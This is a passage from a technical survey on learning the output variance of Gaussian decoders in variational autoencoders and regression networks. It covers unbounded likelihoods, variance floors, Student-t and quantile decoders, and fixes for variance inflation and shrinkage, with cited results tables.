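3. To generate an image, draw from the second VAE's prior, decode to a code for the first VAE, and decode that to an image.

The original problem does not arise in the second VAE, because the codes fill their whole space. They vary with the data along the r used dimensions, and the encoder fills the others with noise. The surface now has as many dimensions as the space around it, so the term (D − r) log σ² disappears. Dai and Wipf prove that a Gaussian VAE can then match the density arbitrarily closely, and that the loss reaches its minimum only if it does. An ordinary autoencoder could not replace the first VAE unless its code had about r dimensions, because it adds no noise to fill unused dimensions.

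The two models also need to be trained separately. When Dai and Wipf trained them jointly, the results were on average no better than those of the first VAE alone. They attribute this to the reconstruction term, which leads the joint model to use its extra parameters to fit the surface slightly better.

They measured image quality with the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), a score of how far generated images are from real ones, where lower is better. The comparison included generative adversarial networks (GANs), which learn by trying to fool a second network that tells real images from generated ones. All the models used a common architecture. The VAE scores are averages over ten runs from 2019:

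| Model | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VAE, σ² fixed at 1 | 52.0 | 84.6 | 160.5 | 55.9 |
| VAE, σ² learned | 54.5 | 60.0 | 76.7 | 60.5 |
| Two-stage VAE | 12.6 | 29.3 | 72.9 | 44.4 |
| Best GAN at default settings | about 10 | about 32 | about 70 | about 65 |

Learning σ² gave the best reconstructions on all four datasets, but it made generated images slightly worse on MNIST and CelebA. This would be expected if the first VAE learns the surface but not the density. The second stage produced most of the improvement in generated images on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CelebA, while on CIFAR-10 nearly all of it came from learning σ². The GAN score for CelebA is not quite comparable because those images were cropped differently.

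Latent diffusion models still use the two-stage idea, training an autoencoder first and then a separate model of its codes. *Deep Generative Models through the Lens of the Manifold Hypothesis* (Loaiza-Ganem and Ross, 2024) shows that such training approximately minimises the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far one must move probability to turn one distribution into another. Unlike the likelihood, this distance remains meaningful when the data lie on a thin surface. The mismatch persists in single-stage VAEs, and *ARD-VAE* (2025) lists it among their common failures.

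### The case for letting the variance fall

As the learned variance goes to zero, the gradients go to infinity. Dai, Wenliang and Wipf argue that preventing this can do harm, because the steep gradients push a VAE toward the smallest sufficient code.

The example is a curve folded inside a tiny square. One decoder copies two small coordinates from the code. Another unrolls the curve and needs only one coordinate, but that coordinate may be large. If the penalty on each coordinate has a limited slope, then in a small enough square, two tiny coordinates have a lower total penalty than one large one. For the single coordinate to always have the lower penalty, the penalty must rise infinitely steeply at zero and then flatten out.

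The KL term takes on this shape as σ² falls. If the codes follow the prior, each used dimension adds ½ log(1 + aⱼ/σ²) nats to it on average. At σ² = 0.0001, a dimension with aⱼ = 0.01 adds 2.3 nats, and one with aⱼ = 1 adds 4.6. Starting to use a dimension therefore increases the KL term substantially, while raising aⱼ a hundredfold only doubles the dimension's contribution.

This leads to a theorem about autoencoders whose loss combines a penalty on the reconstruction error with a penalty on the size of each latent dimension. If both penalties have bounded slopes, then for some combination of data and decoder, the minimum either reconstructs the data imperfectly or uses more than r dimensions. This worst-case result rules out a universal guarantee, but penalties with bounded slopes may still work well on a particular set of images.

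Even when the variance should end near zero, learning it can work better than fixing it there from the start. Dai, Wenliang and Wipf trained a VAE on CelebA with a learned σ², then retrained the same network with σ² fixed at the final learned value. The reconstruction errors were nearly identical, but the codes of the retrained model were much further from the prior, which suggests that it used too many dimensions. The fixed variance produced very large gradients from the first step, when the reconstructions were still poor. A learned variance starts larger and falls with the error, which keeps the loss smooth until the networks are close to a solution.

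Zheng and colleagues tested whether VAEs find the right number of dimensions. They generated data with r intrinsic dimensions, where r was between 2 and 10, embedded them in D = 10, 20 or 30 dimensions, and trained VAEs with 20 latent dimensions. The VAEs used exactly r latent dimensions in 13 of 15 settings. In one of the two failures, r and D were both 10, so the data did not lie on a thin surface. The learned variances ended between 0.000016 and 0.0025.

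The result depended heavily on the starting variance, however. With D = 20 and r = 10, they found:

| Starting σ² | Dimensions used | ELBO |
|---|---|---|
| 0.000000002 | 10 | 28.4 |
| 0.00005 | 9 | 28.6 |
| 1 | 8 | 27.6 |
| 22,000 | 3 | 13.9 |
| 490 million | 1 | 1.7 |

Starting σ² at a tiny value did no harm here, unlike fixing it at a small value on CelebA, probably because a learned σ² can rise when the early errors are large. The ELBO was slightly better with nine dimensions than with the correct ten, so choosing the run with the best ELBO would have given the wrong number of dimensions.

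On MNIST, the same method found that the VAE used 13 of its 32 dimensions. When Zheng and colleagues let the encoder's noise be correlated across dimensions, the VAE used only 8 and reconstructed the digits better, so the count depended partly on the encoder. Newer methods don't give a single number for real images either. *PCAE* (2026) reports its estimates for MNIST and CelebA under two thresholds, and *Sparse Autoencoders, Again?* (2025) warns that even images of one class are unlikely to form a single surface.

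### Instability and wrong surfaces

The steep gradients make training unstable. For an error of typical size σ, the gradient with respect to an output mean is 1/σ, which is 100 at σ² = 0.0001 and 1,000 at σ² = 0.000001. Loaiza-Ganem and Ross prove that numerical instability is unavoidable for high-dimensional likelihoods when the data have few intrinsic dimensions. Dai, Wenliang and Wipf recommend taking smaller steps near the end of training and checking for gradients that keep changing sign, rather than altering the loss.

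A more serious objection is that gradient descent may drive σ² to zero and still find the wrong surface. Koehler and colleagues prove that the loss can go to minus infinity on a surface with too many dimensions, as long as the surface contains the data and has fewer than D dimensions. This is compatible with Zheng and colleagues' theorem, because the loss falls more slowly on a surface with extra dimensions. The difference is only ½ log(1/σ²) per extra dimension, or 4.6 nats at σ² = 0.0001.

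For linear VAEs, gradient descent avoids this problem. Koehler and colleagues prove that it shrinks the decoder's output exponentially fast in every direction where the data do not vary, provided the parameters stay bounded. The proof also assumes infinitely small steps and an encoder variance that is always at its optimum. Their linear models found the right subspace in every setting they tested, but the density on it was wrong.

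Their nonlinear models often did not. One dataset consisted of points on a sphere, padded with zeros to fill a larger space. With r = 2, D = 16 and eight latent dimensions, the VAE used five, and more than half of the points it generated fell inside the sphere. The variance approached zero in all the sphere experiments. The sphere is a hard test because no smooth map flattens the whole of it onto the plane, which breaks the assumptions of both Dai and Wipf and Zheng and colleagues. That could explain why the VAE used one dimension more than the sphere's two, but not why it used three more.

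A second dataset adds one coordinate that is an S-shaped function of the others. Its results are harder to dismiss because it meets the assumption about flattening and the decoder could represent it exactly. With r = 7 and D = 28, the VAE used eight dimensions on average. In one such run, the reconstruction error was about 0.001, yet the generated points formed a Gaussian cloud around the S-shaped surface.

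Koehler and colleagues then stopped σ² from falling below 0.018. With this floor, the VAEs used the correct number of dimensions on the S-shaped data and one too many on the spheres. This benefit disappeared when the floor was about 0.0003. These results count against the advice to let σ² fall freely, at least for small synthetic problems. However, the points generated with the 0.018 floor scattered widely around both surfaces.

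### A near-zero variance as an uncertainty estimate

If the data lie on a surface, a σ² near zero is an accurate estimate of noise uncertainty given the code, because the code determines the data point. It does not measure model uncertainty, because a shared variance is the same at every code, including codes far from any that the encoder produces. In the sphere experiment, someone who used σ as an error bar would have concluded that the generated points were almost exact, although most lay where there were no data.

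A tiny σ² also doesn't mean that the model will reconstruct new data well. Dai and Wipf warn that a sufficiently complex decoder can memorise a finite training set, even with a single latent dimension. The training error and σ² would then be close to zero, but errors on new data could be large. Comparing σ² with the mean squared error on held-out data would reveal this problem.

A small variance can still help detect unfamiliar inputs indirectly. A decoder restricted to a thin surface cannot reproduce points away from it, so those points have large reconstruction errors. Dai, Wenliang and Wipf report that a VAE trained on Fashion-MNIST could reliably distinguish MNIST digits from clothing when its learned σ² came close to zero. Detection relies on each input's reconstruction error, since σ² is the same for all inputs.

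With one shared variance, the likelihood becomes infinite only if the decoder reproduces all the training data, but with a variance network, fitting a single data point can be enough.

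## A variance network that makes the likelihood infinite

A variance network can shrink σ² toward zero for one data point and keep it large for the rest, so the likelihood has no maximum, even for data that fill the whole space. The likelihood of a Gaussian mixture has no maximum for the same reason, and that case is simple enough to work out by hand.

### One narrow component in a mixture

A mixture of two Gaussians draws each data point from one of two components, each with its own weight, mean and variance. Suppose a mixture fitted to ten data points starts with all its weight on a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1, and half the weight then moves to a second Gaussian with standard deviation σ, centred exactly on one of the points. The other nine points keep at least half their density, so each loses at most log 2 = 0.69 nats of log-likelihood, and together they lose at most 6.24. The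 density at the chosen point contains a term proportional to 1/σ^D, where D is the dimension of the data. The total log-likelihood therefore goes to infinity as σ shrinks to zero, although the second Gaussian describes only one point.

The required width of the second Gaussian depends on the number of dimensions, D. If the chosen point is at the centre of the wide Gaussian, the move multiplies the density there by (1 + 1/σ^D)/2. This outweighs a loss of 6.24 nats elsewhere only if 1/σ^D exceeds 1,023. In one dimension, σ must be below about 0.001. In 784 dimensions, any σ below about 0.99 is enough, and σ = 0.1 gives a net gain of about 1,798 nats.

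The centre is also the least favourable place to do this. A typical draw from a 784-dimensional unit Gaussian lies about 28 units from the centre, where the density is far lower. Moving half the weight onto such a point gains about 385 nats even at σ = 1. *Penalized maximum likelihood for multivariate Gaussian mixture* reports that these failures become more frequent as the dimension grows.

More data gives little protection. With 60,000 points, the narrow component needs only 1/60,000 of the weight, which lowers the total log-likelihood of the other points by about 1 nat, whereas moving half the weight could lower it by 41,600 nats. In 784 dimensions, a σ of about 0.985 makes up for the 1-nat loss and for the component's tiny weight.

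*Consistency of the MLE under mixture models* (Chen, 2016) answers the common objection that a component's mean has zero probability of landing exactly on a data point. The fitting procedure chooses the mean after seeing the data, so it can place the mean exactly on a data point. Chen also proves that the problem disappears if all the components share one variance and their number is known. Narrowing a shared variance penalises every point that is not on a mean, and with enough data the maximum-likelihood estimate converges to the true mixture.

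### A decoder with one hidden unit

A VAE is a mixture with infinitely many components, one for each latent code, weighted by the prior. Mattei and Frellsen (2018), in *Leveraging the Exact Likelihood of Deep Latent Variable Models*, show that a very small decoder can reproduce the failure. Its single hidden unit computes tanh(α w·z), where w is any nonzero direction in latent space and α is a positive number. The outputs are

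μ(z) = xᵢ

σ²(z) = exp(α tanh(α w·z) − α)

The mean is the same training point xᵢ for every code. As α grows, the hidden unit approaches a step function that separates the two halves of latent space. Where w·z is positive, tanh approaches 1, so the exponent approaches 0 and the variance approaches 1. Where w·z is negative, tanh approaches −1 and the variance approaches exp(−2α), which is about 0.00005 at α = 5.

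Theorem 1 states that the log-likelihood of the training set goes to infinity as α does, for every choice of training point and every nonzero w. The proof treats xᵢ and the other points separately:

- At xᵢ the squared error is zero for every code, so the density given a code is (2πσ²)^(−D/2). On the negative half of latent space this goes to infinity, and the prior gives that half a fixed positive probability. The average over codes therefore goes to infinity too.
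- For any other point xⱼ, the codes on the positive half are enough to keep the density up. The variance there approaches 1, so the density at xⱼ stays above a constant that depends on its distance from xᵢ. Its log-likelihood cannot fall below a finite limit.

The construction works for any continuous prior with mean zero, not only a normal one. The variance is the same for all D outputs, so the failure comes from letting σ² depend on the code and does not require a separate variance for each pixel.

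The resulting model is useless. By Proposition 1, its density is spherically symmetric with a single peak at the training example xᵢ. With a normal prior, half of the generated points are near-copies of xᵢ and the rest are xᵢ plus unit noise. The variance carries no information about uncertainty either, because the direction w that separates low from high variance is arbitrary. Larger networks can approximate this small one, so Mattei and Frellsen expect almost any variance network without a lower limit on its output to have the same problem.

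### Whether training finds these solutions

Training maximises the ELBO, which also diverges in this construction, though in principle it could stay finite while the likelihood diverges. Suppose α = 10, D = 784, w has length 1, and the encoder outputs the prior for xᵢ. Compared with a variance of 1 everywhere, the reconstruction term for xᵢ rises by Dα/2 = 3,920 nats, and its KL term is zero. For the other points, the encoder has to keep the codes on the positive half. A mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.15 along w keep almost all of them there, at a KL penalty of 1.9 nats per point. The gain grows in proportion to α and the penalty only with log α, so for any number of points, a large enough α makes the gain exceed the total penalty.

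Gradient descent may not approach an infinite maximum even when one exists. Kiefer and Wolfowitz described the same problem for mixtures in 1956, yet people still fit mixtures routinely. According to Chen, the usual fitting procedure, the EM algorithm, finds many ordinary local maxima, and the best of these tends to be a good estimate. However, *A data driven equivariant approach to constrained Gaussian mixture modeling* (2016) cites a result that if EM comes too close to a degenerate solution, it is drawn to it and diverges extremely fast.

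Mattei and Frellsen tested this for VAEs on Frey Faces, a set of small grey images of one man's face. They trained two models with five latent dimensions and 200 hidden units, using batches of 10 images and a learning rate of 0.0001. One model had an unconstrained variance network, and the other had a minimum variance of 2⁻⁴ = 0.0625. The unconstrained model's ELBO kept rising and appeared to diverge, while the model generalised increasingly badly. The experiment used only one small dataset, and it does not establish that the decoder came to resemble the one in the theorem.

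In *Student-t Variational Autoencoder for Robust Density Estimation*, Takahashi, Iwata and colleagues (2018) trained a VAE on three-dimensional records of e-mail traffic, some of which form very tight clusters. The loss was unstable throughout and jumped sharply at epoch 983. The increase came from the data points with the smallest decoder variances, for which even a slight error in the mean amounts to many standard deviations.

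Pixels that never change make zero variance easier to reach. In MNIST the corners are always black, so the best variance there is exactly zero, as it is for any data on a lower-dimensional surface. Dehaene and Brossard (2021), in *Re-parameterizing VAEs for stability*, trained variance networks on MNIST with no lower limit on the variance. When a sigmoid kept the means between 0 and 1, every run ended in numerical errors, because a sigmoid can bring the mean arbitrarily close to zero, the value of a black pixel. Without the sigmoid the runs avoided these errors, but the smallest variance they reached depended heavily on the learning rate, which in effect set a lower limit.

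### A floor on the variance

The most direct fix is to choose the variance floor ξ deliberately. If no variance can fall below ξ, the decoder's density is at most (2πξ)^(−D/2) at every latent code, and so is its average over codes. The log-likelihood of n data points is therefore at most −nD log √(2πξ), as Proposition 2 of Mattei and Frellsen states. Adding ξ to the output of the variance network enforces the floor. Clipping small values instead introduces discontinuities, which Shao and colleagues warn may hinder stable optimisation.

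The choice of ξ matters a great deal. For images with 784 pixels between 0 and 1, the limits are:

| Floor ξ | Smallest σ | Highest possible log-likelihood per image (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0625 | 0.25 | 366 |
| 0.0001 | 0.01 | 2,890 |
| 0.0000013 | 0.0011 | 4,601 |

The floor in the first row, taken from the Frey Faces experiment, is too high for the image with a mean squared error of 0.01, which scored 693 nats with a well-chosen shared variance. This may be why Mattei and Frellsen got better results on Frey Faces by stopping the unconstrained model than by imposing the floor on the VAE. They stopped it when its ELBO reached an upper limit on the likelihood, which they computed from a Gaussian mixture with the same floor.

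Dehaene and Brossard derived the floor in the last row from the rounding of pixel values. Rounding to whole grey levels leaves an uncertainty one level wide, and a uniform distribution of that width has a standard deviation of 1/√12, or 0.29 levels. With this floor and sigmoid means, their MNIST runs were stable and reached a negative log-likelihood of 4.56, compared with 6.06 for a shared variance (lower is better).

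A floor on the variance guarantees that the likelihood has a maximum, but that maximum may be a bad model. Mattei and Frellsen prove that under a floor, the best mixture of any kind needs at most n Gaussians for n training points, and that a sufficiently flexible decoder can come arbitrarily close to its likelihood. If the floor is small compared with the distances between data points, that best mixture puts one narrow Gaussian on each training point, which amounts to memorising the training set.

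### Penalties on the weights or the variance

Weight decay, which penalises large weights, also works against the construction, because α has to go to infinity. Kingma and Welling used a small amount of it in *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes* (2013), by placing a standard normal prior on every weight. In the decoder with one hidden unit, α appears in D output weights and D biases, which adds a penalty of about Dα². The gain at xᵢ is only about Dα, so the penalty is larger beyond α = 1. But a wide network can produce the same change in variance from many small weights, with a much lower penalty. Mattei and Frellsen say only that weight decay is likely to help.

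A penalty can also act on the variance itself. Takahashi and colleagues tried subtracting b/σ² from the objective for each output, which changes the best variance from the squared error to the squared error plus 2b. With b = 1, the best variance was never below 2, although they had scaled the data to a variance of 1, and the results were poor. With b = 0.001, training was again unstable on three of five datasets. The penalty therefore requires tuning b, which takes repeated training runs. For mixtures, Chen proves that a similar penalty restores convergence to the true distribution even if its strength shrinks as the data grow, but that proof does not cover neural decoders.

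### Discrete outputs and noisy pixels

The likelihood cannot become infinite if the decoder outputs probabilities instead of densities. A probability is at most 1, so its logarithm is at most 0, and Proposition 3 shows that the likelihood is bounded for black-and-white pixels, whatever network is used. However, this decoder has no variance to learn, and it suits only data that are really discrete.

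Ordinary images are discrete too, since most files store each pixel as one of 256 values. *A note on the evaluation of generative models* (Theis, van den Oord and Bethge, 2015) points out that a continuous density can put ever narrower spikes on those values and reach an arbitrarily high likelihood, even on test images. Adding uniform noise one grey level wide prevents this. By Jensen's inequality, the log-density averaged over the noise is then at most the log of the total probability within that grey level, and this log cannot exceed 0. For 784 pixels rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the limit becomes 784 × log 256, or about 4,347 nats per image. *Flow++* (2019) concludes that a model trained with this noise cannot collapse onto the discrete values.

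This guarantee requires fresh noise at every training step. If someone adds noise once and stores the result, the training set is again a finite list of points, and Theorem 1 applies to it. The method also needs data with a known rounding step. *Information Theoretic Learning for Diffusion Models with Warm Start* (2025) says the method remains standard practice, but that in diffusion models the noise creates a mismatch between training and evaluation that lowers the likelihood.

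### The Student-t decoder

Takahashi and colleagues mainly propose replacing the Gaussian with a distribution that penalizes large errors less. They give the precision 1/σ² a Gamma distribution, whose two parameters the decoder computes from the code, and integrate the precision out exactly. The result is a Student-t distribution with centre μ(z), precision λ(z) and ν(z) degrees of freedom, where ν(z) sets how heavy the tails are. An error of 100 standard deviations lowers a Gaussian log-density by 5,000 nats, whereas an error of 100 times the scale 1/√λ lowers a Student-t log-density with ν = 3 by about 16 nats.

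They compared the decoders on five datasets in 2018, with ten runs each and early stopping on validation data. The table gives the average log-likelihood on test data:

| Decoder | SMTP (e-mail traffic) | Aloi | Thyroid | Cancer | Satellite |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | −1.2 | 45.4 | 15.5 | −18.7 | −1.9 |
| Gaussian with penalty, b = 0.001 | −1.9 | 30.4 | 18.0 | −19.0 | −1.9 |
| Gaussian with penalty, b = 1 | −4.9 | −38.2 | −31.3 | −45.9 | −50.9 |
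| Student-t | 0.8 | 77.0 | 69.5 | −18.3 | −1.8 |

The Student-t decoder did much better than the Gaussian decoder on SMTP, Aloi and Thyroid, where Gaussian training was unstable. On Cancer and Satellite, where Gaussian training was stable, the two decoders' results were statistically indistinguishable.

The heavy tails make training steadier, but they do not bound the likelihood. The density at the centre is proportional to √λ for each output, and λ(z) has no upper limit, so the construction with one hidden unit makes the likelihood infinite here as well. If ν can approach zero, this can happen even with a shared λ. Suppose the distribution is centred on one of ten points and λ grows. For each output, the log-likelihood of that point rises by ½ log λ and that of each other point falls by (ν/2) log λ, so the total goes to infinity whenever ν is below 1/9.

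A decoder can have a high likelihood and still produce poor images, as a later test shows. Stirn and Knowles (2020), in *Variational Variance*, trained several decoders on Fashion-MNIST and kept ν above 3. The Student-t decoder had the highest log-likelihood, 3,135 nats compared with 2,154 for a Gaussian with a variance network, but its reconstructions and samples were unrecognisable. Its typical error per pixel was 0.29, while a Gaussian with σ² fixed at 0.001 had an error of 0.09. Stirn and Knowles instead keep a distribution over the precision and add a KL penalty for departing from a fixed Gamma prior. This penalty acts as a soft floor on the variance. That model's log-likelihood was only 1,202 nats, but its typical error was 0.11 and its samples were crisp.

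## Errors from training the mean and the variance together

With the encoder held fixed, training a decoder is a regression problem. The input is a latent code, the target is the data point it came from, and the network predicts a mean and a variance for each output. Much of the evidence on how training the mean and variance together goes wrong comes from ordinary regression rather than VAEs.

Two opposite errors can occur. In variance inflation, the variance grows to account for the errors of a badly fitted mean, and the mean then stops improving. In variance shrinkage, the mean fits the training data too closely, and the variance ends up too small for new data.

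### How a large variance preserves a bad fit

The gradient with respect to the mean is the error divided by σ², so an output with a large variance gets a weak correction. Suppose σ has adjusted to match each output's error. An error of 1 then gives a gradient of size 1, and an error of 0.1 gives one of size 0.1/0.01 = 10. With σ² fixed at 1, the sizes would be 1 and 0.1. Learning the variance therefore gives more weight to the outputs that the network already fits well.

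Seitzer, Tavakoli and colleagues demonstrated this in *On the Pitfalls of Heteroscedastic Uncertainty Estimation with Probabilistic Neural Networks* (2022), using a sine curve of amplitude 0.4 with noise of standard deviation 0.01. A network trained on squared error found the best fit within 100,000 updates, but one trained on the Gaussian log-likelihood still missed part of the curve after ten million. Changing the optimiser did not bring the typical error below 0.1, ten times the standard deviation of the noise.

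The true curve minimises both losses, so this is a failure of optimisation. The network first learns roughly the best straight line and raises the variance to match the errors. Errors above and below the line cancel, so there is little gradient to bend it. When one part of the curve fits, the variance there drops toward the noise level and the gradients from that part dominate. If the mean is still flat elsewhere, the typical error there is about 0.28, and each of those points has about 1/800 of the weight of a well-fitted one.

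Giving less weight to points with a large variance is correct if the variance comes from noise. But the predicted variance can also be large because the mean has not learned a pattern yet, and the loss gives those points less weight too. Seitzer and colleagues also trained networks to predict how an object slides when an agent acts on it. The log-likelihood loss in effect ignored the most important points, which captured the physical interactions, by assigning them high variance.

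### Reweighting the loss

Seitzer and colleagues multiply each point's loss by its own predicted variance raised to a power between 0 and 1. They call the power β, but it has nothing to do with the KL weight. The training code treats the multiplier as a constant, so the network cannot lower the loss by changing it. The gradient with respect to the mean becomes

(μ − x) / σ^(2 − 2 × power)

A power of 0 gives the ordinary Gaussian loss, and a power of 1 gives the squared-error gradient for the mean. At 0.5, which they recommend, the error in that gradient is divided by σ instead of σ². In the example above, the errors of 1 and 0.1 would then both give the mean a gradient of size 1. The best variance for a given mean is still the squared error.

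With a power of 0.5, the network fitted the sine curve without difficulty. On the sliding object, the typical error fell from 0.019 to 0.006. They also trained VAEs on two image datasets:

| Reconstruction loss | MNIST error | MNIST log-likelihood | Fashion-MNIST error | Fashion-MNIST log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Gaussian | 0.237 | 2,116 | 0.170 | 1,940 |
| Reweighted, power 0.5 | 0.151 | 2,220 | 0.125 | 1,639 |
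| Reweighted, power 1 | 0.152 | 1,706 | 0.138 | 1,142 |
| Student-t | 0.273 | 4,291 | 0.182 | 2,857 |

The errors are root mean squared errors per pixel. The log-likelihoods are computed with codes the encoder produces from the same image, so they do not include the KL term and are not comparable with an ELBO. Reweighting improved the reconstructions on both datasets, but on Fashion-MNIST it lowered the log-likelihood by about 300 nats even at a power of 0.5. The Student-t decoder again had the best log-likelihood and the worst reconstructions.

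In a VAE, reweighting has a side effect that it does not have in ordinary regression. When σ² is below 1, it scales down the reconstruction term but not the KL term. For pixels with σ² = 0.01, the squared error gets the weight it would normally have at σ² = 0.1 if the power is 0.5, or at σ² = 1 if the power is 1. This weakens the pressure on the encoder to store information, which might explain why a power of 1 did worse than 0.5 on Fashion-MNIST, although the experiments do not test this.

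### Keeping the variance out of the mean's training

A simpler way to prevent inflation is to train the mean first on squared error, freeze it, and then fit the variance. For ordinary regression with one shared variance, Stirn and Knowles note that this gives the exact maximum-likelihood solution, with σ² equal to the mean squared residual. The method is not exact for a VAE, because σ² affects what the encoder learns during training.

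In *Faithful Heteroscedastic Regression with Neural Networks*, Stirn, Wessels and colleagues (2022) list the drawbacks of training the mean first and the variance afterwards when the variance depends on the input. The practitioner must decide when the mean has converged, and stopping too early leaves the mean permanently poor. The two networks also cannot share layers, so the variance network may have to relearn features that the mean network has already learned.

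Their alternative trains the mean and the variance together but makes two changes to the gradients. The first multiplies the mean's gradient by σ², which cancels the division by σ² and leaves the plain squared-error gradient. The second stops the variance's gradient before it reaches any layers that the two outputs share. They prove that, given the same starting point and random numbers, every update to the mean is then identical to the update in a network with no variance output.

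Both changes are necessary to match the accuracy of a network that predicts only the mean. On the yacht dataset, one of eleven small regression benchmarks, the typical error on held-out data was 0.657 with the ordinary loss and 0.023 with the mean-only network. The first change alone reduced the error to 0.135, the second alone reduced it to 0.454, and the two together matched the mean-only network.

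However, a model can learn an accurate mean and still learn a poor variance. On the Boston housing data, separating the gradients gave the lowest error of any method, but the held-out log-likelihood was −17.4, compared with −2.0 for the ordinary loss and −1.0 for a variance fixed at 1. Since the mean was accurate, the low likelihood suggests that some variances were far too small.

Stirn and colleagues also applied the method to VAEs. On MNIST, the typical error per pixel fell from 2.27 with the ordinary loss to 0.76 with separated gradients. On Fashion-MNIST, it fell from 1.61 to 0.92. The errors can exceed 1 because they had rescaled the pixels.

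The rescaling gives the encoder exactly the gradients of a VAE with σ² = 1, whatever variance the decoder outputs. On MNIST, where the mean squared error was 0.58, a variance of 1 was close to the right value. For pixels between 0 and 1 with a mean squared error of 0.01, it would be a hundred times too large. Dividing the squared-error term by a sensible shared variance would avoid this.

They also used the VAE to separate noise from the decoder's errors. They trained one model on clean digits and another on the same digits with noise added in a rectangular patch, whose angle depended on the digit. For clean images, the variance was highest along the edges of the strokes, where compression loses detail. Subtracting this variance from the variance for noisy images recovered the shape of the patch. The method requires a clean version of the data, which users rarely have.

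### The natural parametrisation

Immer, Palumbo and colleagues (2023), in *Effective Bayesian Heteroscedastic Regression with Deep Neural Networks*, keep the Gaussian loss but change what the network outputs. Instead of the mean and variance, it predicts the two natural parameters of the Gaussian:

η₁ = μ/σ²

η₂ = −1/(2σ²)

The Gaussian's second natural parameter, η₂, must be negative. *On the Identifiability and Estimation of Causal Location-Scale Noise Models* (2022) ensures this by setting η₂ to −½ times the exponential of a network output.

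The derivatives of the loss become μ − x for η₁ and σ² + μ² − x² for η₂, so neither is divided by the variance. A small change in η₁ also moves the mean by σ² times that change, so the mean moves further where the variance is large, which counteracts inflation. But the mean now equals −η₁/(2η₂), so changing η₂ also moves the mean unless η₁ changes to compensate.

This coupling may make predictions less accurate. Bahl, Elmer and colleagues (2026), in *Amplitude Uncertainties Everywhere All at Once*, trained networks to replace slow calculations of scattering amplitudes, which determine the probability of each outcome of a particle collision at the Large Hadron Collider. With noise-free training data, the ordinary Gaussian loss gave the most accurate predictions, followed by squared error and then the natural parametrisation. Bahl and colleagues suggest that without noise the variance reflects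 only the model's own errors, and that spreading these over both parameters makes optimisation harder. When they added 5% noise everywhere, the two Gaussian versions performed similarly and squared error was still worse. They expect the natural parametrisation to help mainly when the noise varies across the data.

### When learning the variance improves the mean

The physics results conflict with the idea that learning a variance always harms the mean. *Halo* (Cataldo, 2026) gives stronger evidence against it from electricity price forecasting. Cataldo added a scale output to three existing forecasting models and compared mean squared error and mean absolute error on five markets. The forecasts improved in 28 of the 30 comparisons, and average squared error fell by 2.6% to 16.5%, depending on the model.

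This is limited evidence about Gaussian decoders for two reasons. The largest improvement came from a model with a Laplace distribution, whose loss grows with the absolute error instead of its square. The two Gaussian models improved by 2.6% and 3.7%. Cataldo trained them with the reweighted loss of Seitzer and colleagues at a power of 0.5, and they might have done worse with the ordinary Gaussian loss.

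Cataldo contrasts his results with those of Stirn and colleagues and leaves open when each applies. A plausible explanation is that the variance comes from different sources. Electricity prices have periods that nobody can forecast well, and giving those periods less weight lets the network learn what is predictable. In images, much of the variance comes from edges that the decoder reproduces inaccurately, and giving those less weight makes the reconstruction worse. The amplitude data do not fit this explanation, because they contained no noise and the ordinary loss still did best.

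### Overfitting makes the variance too small

The variance can shrink too far even when the likelihood stays finite. Suppose the mean squared error per output is 0.001 on the training data and 0.004 on new data. Training sets σ² to about 0.001. On new data, the squared-error part of the loss then averages 0.004/0.002 = 2 nats per output, compared with 0.5 at the best variance of 0.004. The smaller variance lowers the logarithmic part by ½ log 4 = 0.69 nats, so the total loss is 0.81 nats per output higher, or about 630 nats for an image of 784 pixels, even though the mean is the same.

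In *On the Effect of Regularization on Nonparametric Mean-Variance Regression*, Wong-Toi, Boyd and colleagues (2025) connect shrinkage with the opposite error by studying very flexible networks with penalties on the complexity of the mean and the variance. If the penalty on the mean is too weak, the mean passes through nearly every training target and leaves no residual. If the penalty is too strong, the mean flattens and the model treats the pattern in the data as noise. The change from one error to the other can be abrupt, and only a fairly narrow range of settings avoids both.

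They prove that the likelihood has no finite optimum if the mean, the variance or both are unpenalised. An unpenalised mean can fit every target exactly. If the variance is unpenalised, one exact fit is enough to make the likelihood unbounded, as in Mattei and Frellsen's construction.

Finding two suitable penalties takes many training runs. Wong-Toi and colleagues reduce the search to one dimension, but even that may take too much computation for a large model. Another option is to train a variance network together with a Bayesian neural network, which represents uncertainty about its own weights. *Cooperative Bayesian and variance networks disentangle aleatoric and epistemic uncertainties* (2025) reports that this also improved the mean.

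### Predicting quantiles instead of a variance

Akrami, Aydore and colleagues (2020), in *Addressing Variance Shrinkage in Variational Autoencoders using Quantile Regression*, replace the decoder's mean and variance with two quantiles for each pixel, the median and the 15th percentile. They treat the 15th percentile as one standard deviation below the mean. For a Gaussian it is 1.04 standard deviations below, so this overestimates σ by about 4%.

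To learn a quantile at level α, the network minimises the pinball loss. If the true value x is above the prediction q, the loss is α(x − q), and if it is below, the loss is (1 − α)(q − x). At α = 0.15, the loss for predicting too high is almost six times the loss for predicting too low by the same amount, and the average loss is lowest when 15% of the values fall below the prediction. The loss is never negative, so the network cannot reduce it without limit by making the distribution extremely narrow.

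On Fashion-MNIST, the validation loss of an ordinary VAE with a variance network diverged. The quantile version trained stably and gave high variance along the outlines of the clothes. Akrami and colleagues then tested both models on finding brain lesions. They trained on scans from 231 people with few lesions, and marked a pixel in a new scan as abnormal if its error was large compared with σ. The ordinary VAE marked most of the brain as abnormal. On scans of 15 stroke patients, it scored 0.56 for separating lesions from healthy tissue, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, while the quantile version scored 0.94.

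This score depends only on how the pixels rank, so multiplying every variance by the same factor would not change it. A constant-factor error in the ordinary VAE's variances therefore cannot explain the gap. The test did not include a VAE with a variance floor or a shared variance, which might have closed much of that gap.

Quantile regression removes the infinite reward for shrinking the variance, but it does not prevent overfitting. If a decoder reproduces every training image exactly, both quantiles equal the training value, and the pinball loss and the implied variance are both zero. The pinball loss also has a fixed scale relative to the KL term, so the size of the pixel values again determines how much information the code carries. A follow-up, *Deep Quantile Regression for Uncertainty Estimation in Unsupervised and Supervised Lesion Detection* (2021), extended the approach to networks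 trained on labelled lesions.

### Fitting the variance on held-out data

Shrinkage comes from fitting the mean and the variance to the same data, so a direct remedy is to fit the variance to data not used to fit the mean. In the example above, this would set σ² to 0.004 and recover the 0.81 nats per output.

Jordahn, Harrison and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Heteroskedastic Regression*, extend this idea to variances that depend on the input:

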